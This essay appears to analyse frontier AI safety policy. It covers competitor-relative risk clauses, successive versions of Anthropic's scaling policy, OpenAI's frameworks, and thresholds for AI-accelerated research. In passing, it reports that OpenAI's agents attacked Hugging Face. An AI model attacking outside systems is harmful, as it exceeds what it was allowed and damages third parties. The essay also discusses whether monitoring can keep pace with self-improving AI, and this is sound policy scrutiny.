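The claim that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier is plausible but harder to judge. A company that profits from staying there has an interest in believing it, and every competitor can make the same claim. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates take competitors' future models into account, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

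### Trains and human drivers

European transport regulation has a relative rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a new signalling system replaces one that has two serious accidents per billion train-kilometres, it may have at most two. If it has only one, the next replacement may have at most one.

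The rail rule uses a good existing system as its baseline, so it becomes stricter as systems improve. A competitor clause uses a poorly protected model instead, and becomes looser when any developer lowers its standards. The rail rule still allows a new system to be as dangerous as the old one, so if the best existing systems are bad, it only prevents new ones from being worse.

New trains usually replace old ones, so requiring them to be "at least as good" keeps the total risk from rising as long as traffic stays the same. A new AI model often adds to what is already in use, because rival models remain available and people may ask it about things they would otherwise have asked a doctor about, or not asked anyone. Requiring each new model to be at least as safe as existing ones would end the 10% increases in the earlier example, but total harm could still grow with the number of users.

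A common benchmark for automated vehicles is the human driver. Manufacturers cannot lower it, because a car maker gains nothing if a rival's cars crash more often, and many accident records are available for comparison. But someone has to decide which drivers count. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or on their phones, so a vehicle that only matches it would be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

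The human benchmark for automated taxis is usually a crash rate per mile. If human drivers and automated taxis both have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, replacing one with the other leaves the number of deaths unchanged. But if cheap taxis double the distance people travel, deaths double. For AI models, a human benchmark suits tasks that people already perform and the model takes over, such as checking X-rays, but not dangers that no individual person poses, such as answering requests from a million attackers at once.

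### Anthropic's change of policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied an absolute standard, under which the company would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, included an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the company widened this exception into the competitor clause that Williams and colleagues later criticized.

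Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had planned to protect more advanced models against theft by the best-equipped states, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the industry.

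Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists the cases in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment. The first two concern models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
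| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a careless competitor that is close behind or ahead. In that case Anthropic does not commit to a delay, although it would "strongly consider" one.

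Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information, but it admits that it often won't be able to tell which situation applies. In those cases, the old policy required Anthropic to keep the stricter standard, whereas the new one does not commit it to delay.

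The new policy does require more openness. If Anthropic believes that AI poses a high total risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

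Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes claims about absolute risk. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning tendencies in Anthropic's models that conflict with what their developers intend, is low. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". These claims do not depend on how risky a competitor's models are, but without a numerical threshold, readers cannot check whether "low" means the same thing from one report to the next.

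Williams and Freund at first criticised version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought the old clause gave it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that if the industry-wide recommendations are what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

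Version 3.1 later made explicit that Anthropic may consider a pause outside the listed situations, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can evidently pause without having promised to, but a promise would have let competitors and the public know in advance what would make it stop.

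### OpenAI and the European code

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to revise its safety rules. The competitor clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a good candidate for revision, because it does not explain how OpenAI would confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker. A revised clause could require an outside body to check this, set a minimum level of protection that applies whatever competitors do, and exclude harms that grow with the number of users.

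OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses its separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. A competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework cannot excuse the company from a legal duty.

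The European code leaves some room for comparison. It distinguishes between security measures, which protect a model from theft, and safety measures, which prevent it from causing harm in use. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing companies to take openly available models into account for security. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download one that is just as capable. They found it less clear whether a company may use the same argument to weaken its safety measures. That would be harder to justify, since a model with millions of users can harm them even if a similar one can be downloaded.

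## Can a safety limit be set on how much faster AI research becomes?

If AI systems speed up research enough, new capabilities can arrive faster than a developer can prepare for them, even if it tests every model before release. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that automated AI research could by itself make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore set thresholds that compare the pace of progress with an earlier pace.

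Such a ratio is useful as a warning but hard to enforce. Whether a company has exceeded it depends on how the company measures progress, which period it compares with and how much of the speed-up it credits to AI. So far, companies make these choices themselves. A fixed waiting period between generations of models would be easier to check, although it would limit only how often AI systems can improve their successors, not by how much.

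### Why companies use a ratio

Compute is measured in operations and spending in dollars, but AI progress has no agreed unit. A limit of "three units of progress a year" would therefore be meaningless, though a limit of "twice as fast as before" at least sounds clear.

Comparing speeds still requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks in a test, next year's model solves 80%, and the one after that solves 94%. In percentage points, progress slows from 30 a year to 14. But the odds of solving a task rise from 1:1 to 4:1 to about 16:1. They grow about fourfold each year, so on that scale the pace does not change.

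Anthropic's policy illustrates its threshold with a scale of the second kind. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

### The two thresholds

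Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference matters because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

Version 3.4 replaces the dates with two baselines. Progress has to be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over three or more generations of models.

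Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
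| Required speed-up | 2 times | 5 times |
| Baseline | Expected pace and fastest past pace, both without significant AI help | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Duration | Anthropic observes or expects the doubling | Several months |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the speed-up |
| Alternative test | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |

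Anthropic recommends that a developer that crosses its threshold make a strong argument that neither outsiders nor the developer's own employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. If OpenAI crosses the threshold in its own framework, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", or say how to compare one release with another. The threshold would also be met late. If "several months" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make about 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before meeting it. The alternative test might detect the problem earlier, and Anthropic can act when it merely expects a doubling.

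The post would replace the ratio with a fixed level. OpenAI would have to halt when its models could succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. An independent body would judge this using METR's measure of task length. A fixed level avoids the need to choose a baseline period, but the independent body would need a collection of two-month tasks. The level also limits how capable models become, whether they reach it in five years or five weeks.

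OpenAI's wording may also change, since the company has promised to revise its safety rules.

### The earlier rules on effective compute

Companies used to tie the timing of safety tests to effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic still used a fourfold rise as one reason for a new assessment. Anthropic's first policy also had a safety margin, under which a model that passed the tests should still be safe after effective compute had grown sixfold.

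These were relative triggers with the last tested model as the baseline, so tests would become more frequent as progress sped up, without anyone having to declare an acceleration. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples every 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, it quadruples every 3.8 months, and tests come twice as often.

It was hard to predict what a given rise would do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. Its current policy relies on Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together, and on updates about individual models between reports. The safeguards it recommends depend on capability thresholds, including the one for accelerated research.

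### Last year or a fixed past period?

Suppose progress becomes 50% faster every year. The table compares the pace with a fixed starting year and with the year before.

| Years after the start | Pace compared with the start | Pace compared with the year before | Time for a step that first took 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 20 weeks |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13 weeks |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 9 weeks |
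| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4 weeks |

Progress passes a twofold threshold in the second year and a fivefold one in the fourth when measured against the fixed year. It never passes either threshold if each year is compared only with the one before, even though the acceleration continues. Such a threshold therefore needs a fixed baseline, for the same reason that a company should not measure each model's risk only relative to its predecessor.

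Anthropic's second baseline becomes fixed once AI contributes significantly to research, since no later period can count. But Anthropic has to decide when that happened, and the choice can change the result. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The earlier pace was therefore about 8 points a year, and measured against that baseline, 15 is just short of a doubling. If 2024 and 2025 still count as years without significant help from AI, the baseline is 15 points a year and a doubling would be 30.

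Epoch AI does not develop the models it ranks, so its index is a useful check on the companies' own claims. But the index depends on assumptions about how to combine test scores, so a ten-point rise may not represent the same progress at every level. Developers also work on the skills that popular tests measure, so scores can accelerate more than general ability does.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

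A company whose research speeds up may simply have bought more chips or hired more people. If these causes multiply,

total speed-up = speed-up from other causes × speed-up from AI

Suppose a company progresses 2.4 times as fast as in its baseline period, and estimates that extra chips and staff alone would have made it 1.9 times as fast. The factor due to AI is then 2.4/1.9, or about 1.26.

It is unclear whether this company has crossed a twofold threshold. Its speed-up passed 2 only because of AI. But AI's factor of 1.26 is only about a quarter of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling may not count as "substantially attributable" to AI. And if the pace Anthropic would expect without AI includes the extra chips and staff, its first baseline is already 1.9, and progress would have to reach 3.8 to double it.

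The answer also depends on how much faster research would have become with more chips and staff alone, which nobody can observe directly. If research is now 2.4 times as fast as before, and chips and staff alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI's factor is 1.6. If they would have made it 2.2 times as fast, AI's factor is only 1.09. The causes are hard to separate because some of the new chips run the AI systems that help with research. A company that wants to continue has a reason to attribute more of the speedup to chips.

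OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). This ratio measures effort rather than how much faster research became. If an agent's workday contributes as much as a person's, and research speeds up with the square root of total labour, the agents would make research about twice as fast (√4.1 ≈ 2.0). If an agent's workday contributes only a third as much, they would make it about 1.4 times as fast. The same ratio could therefore put a company at Anthropic's threshold or well below it.

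According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to AI automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Outsiders have no obvious way to check how much each factor contributed.

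Anthropic has found such judgments difficult even for an earlier, simpler threshold, which was the full automation of entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of the whole field's progress also requires choosing a baseline and working out how much of the speedup AI caused.

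### Perplexity as a common unit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a unit that all developers could share. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives OpenAI's own results as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower numbers are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says models that scored below 0.8 acquired transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

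OpenAI proposes a perplexity limit tied to monitoring. It would apply whatever AI's share of the research, so nobody would have to measure that share. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a surge of fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly.

Perplexity is less suitable for measuring acceleration. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. If most of the gains in a baseline period came from reasoning, progress measured by perplexity would look slow, and ordinary advances in training afterwards could look like a doubling of the pace.

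He also notes that no model can predict text perfectly and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.5, but 27% if it is 0.65. As models approach the limit, smaller gains in the score may bring larger gains in ability, so progress could accelerate even while the score improves at a steady rate.

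Different developers also test on different texts, which makes their results hard to compare. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) still considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this purpose, because much of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

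### A minimum wait between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed a speed limit that doesn't require measuring progress over time. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits among five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'* (Gupta). Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* (Asianet Newsable).

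This is an absolute limit on each cycle, and its effect on the pace depends on how much each new model adds. If every generation triples effective compute, the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example means two generations a year, ignoring the time needed for training.

| Minimum wait | Most generations in a year | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with two generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
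| 90 days | 4 | 81-fold | 2 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 729-fold | 3 times |
| 14 days | 26 | 2.5 trillion-fold | 13 times |

A 90-day wait would thus limit progress to about the pace at which Anthropic's threshold applies, while a 14-day wait would hardly slow it. The lower rows show the pace the rule would permit, which is faster than a company could achieve in practice because training takes time and chips are limited.

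If each generation brought a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, even the 90-day rule would allow four times the baseline pace. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait. Because the proposal covers only significantly more capable models, a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. The rule is still easier to audit than an acceleration ratio, since an inspector can check when a company finished training a model and when the model began research work.

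### Setting thresholds in advance

Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, want governments to set in advance the threshold at which companies would shift resources to safer work, for instance under a share cap. This would make it harder for a company to choose a favourable baseline after seeing the results.

Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. A rule that applies when the pace doubles could therefore set thresholds of 3.5 and 2.5 months. It would have to state whether reaching one threshold is enough, because progress could accelerate in cybersecurity but not in software development. Fist and colleagues also consider it unclear how much automation will accelerate AI capabilities, which is a reason to collect evidence before imposing burdensome restrictions.

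Their disclosure proposals, however, might leave a regulator with a threshold but no right to the figures that show whether a company has crossed it. They want companies to publish more about AI progress and how much of their research they have automated, but they would not make this compulsory. They would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

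Two bills in Congress would provide some of the missing information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without being prompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research. The second bill sets no ratio or baseline, so a company would have to report this ability before anyone had measured how much it speeds up progress.

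OpenAI has also called for common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's September proposal, international bodies would develop technical standards, including rules for human oversight that prompt an immediate review, and each government would decide whether to make them law. OpenAI does not intend the standards as a licensing system, so they could define how to measure an acceleration while leaving each country to decide whether a company must slow down.
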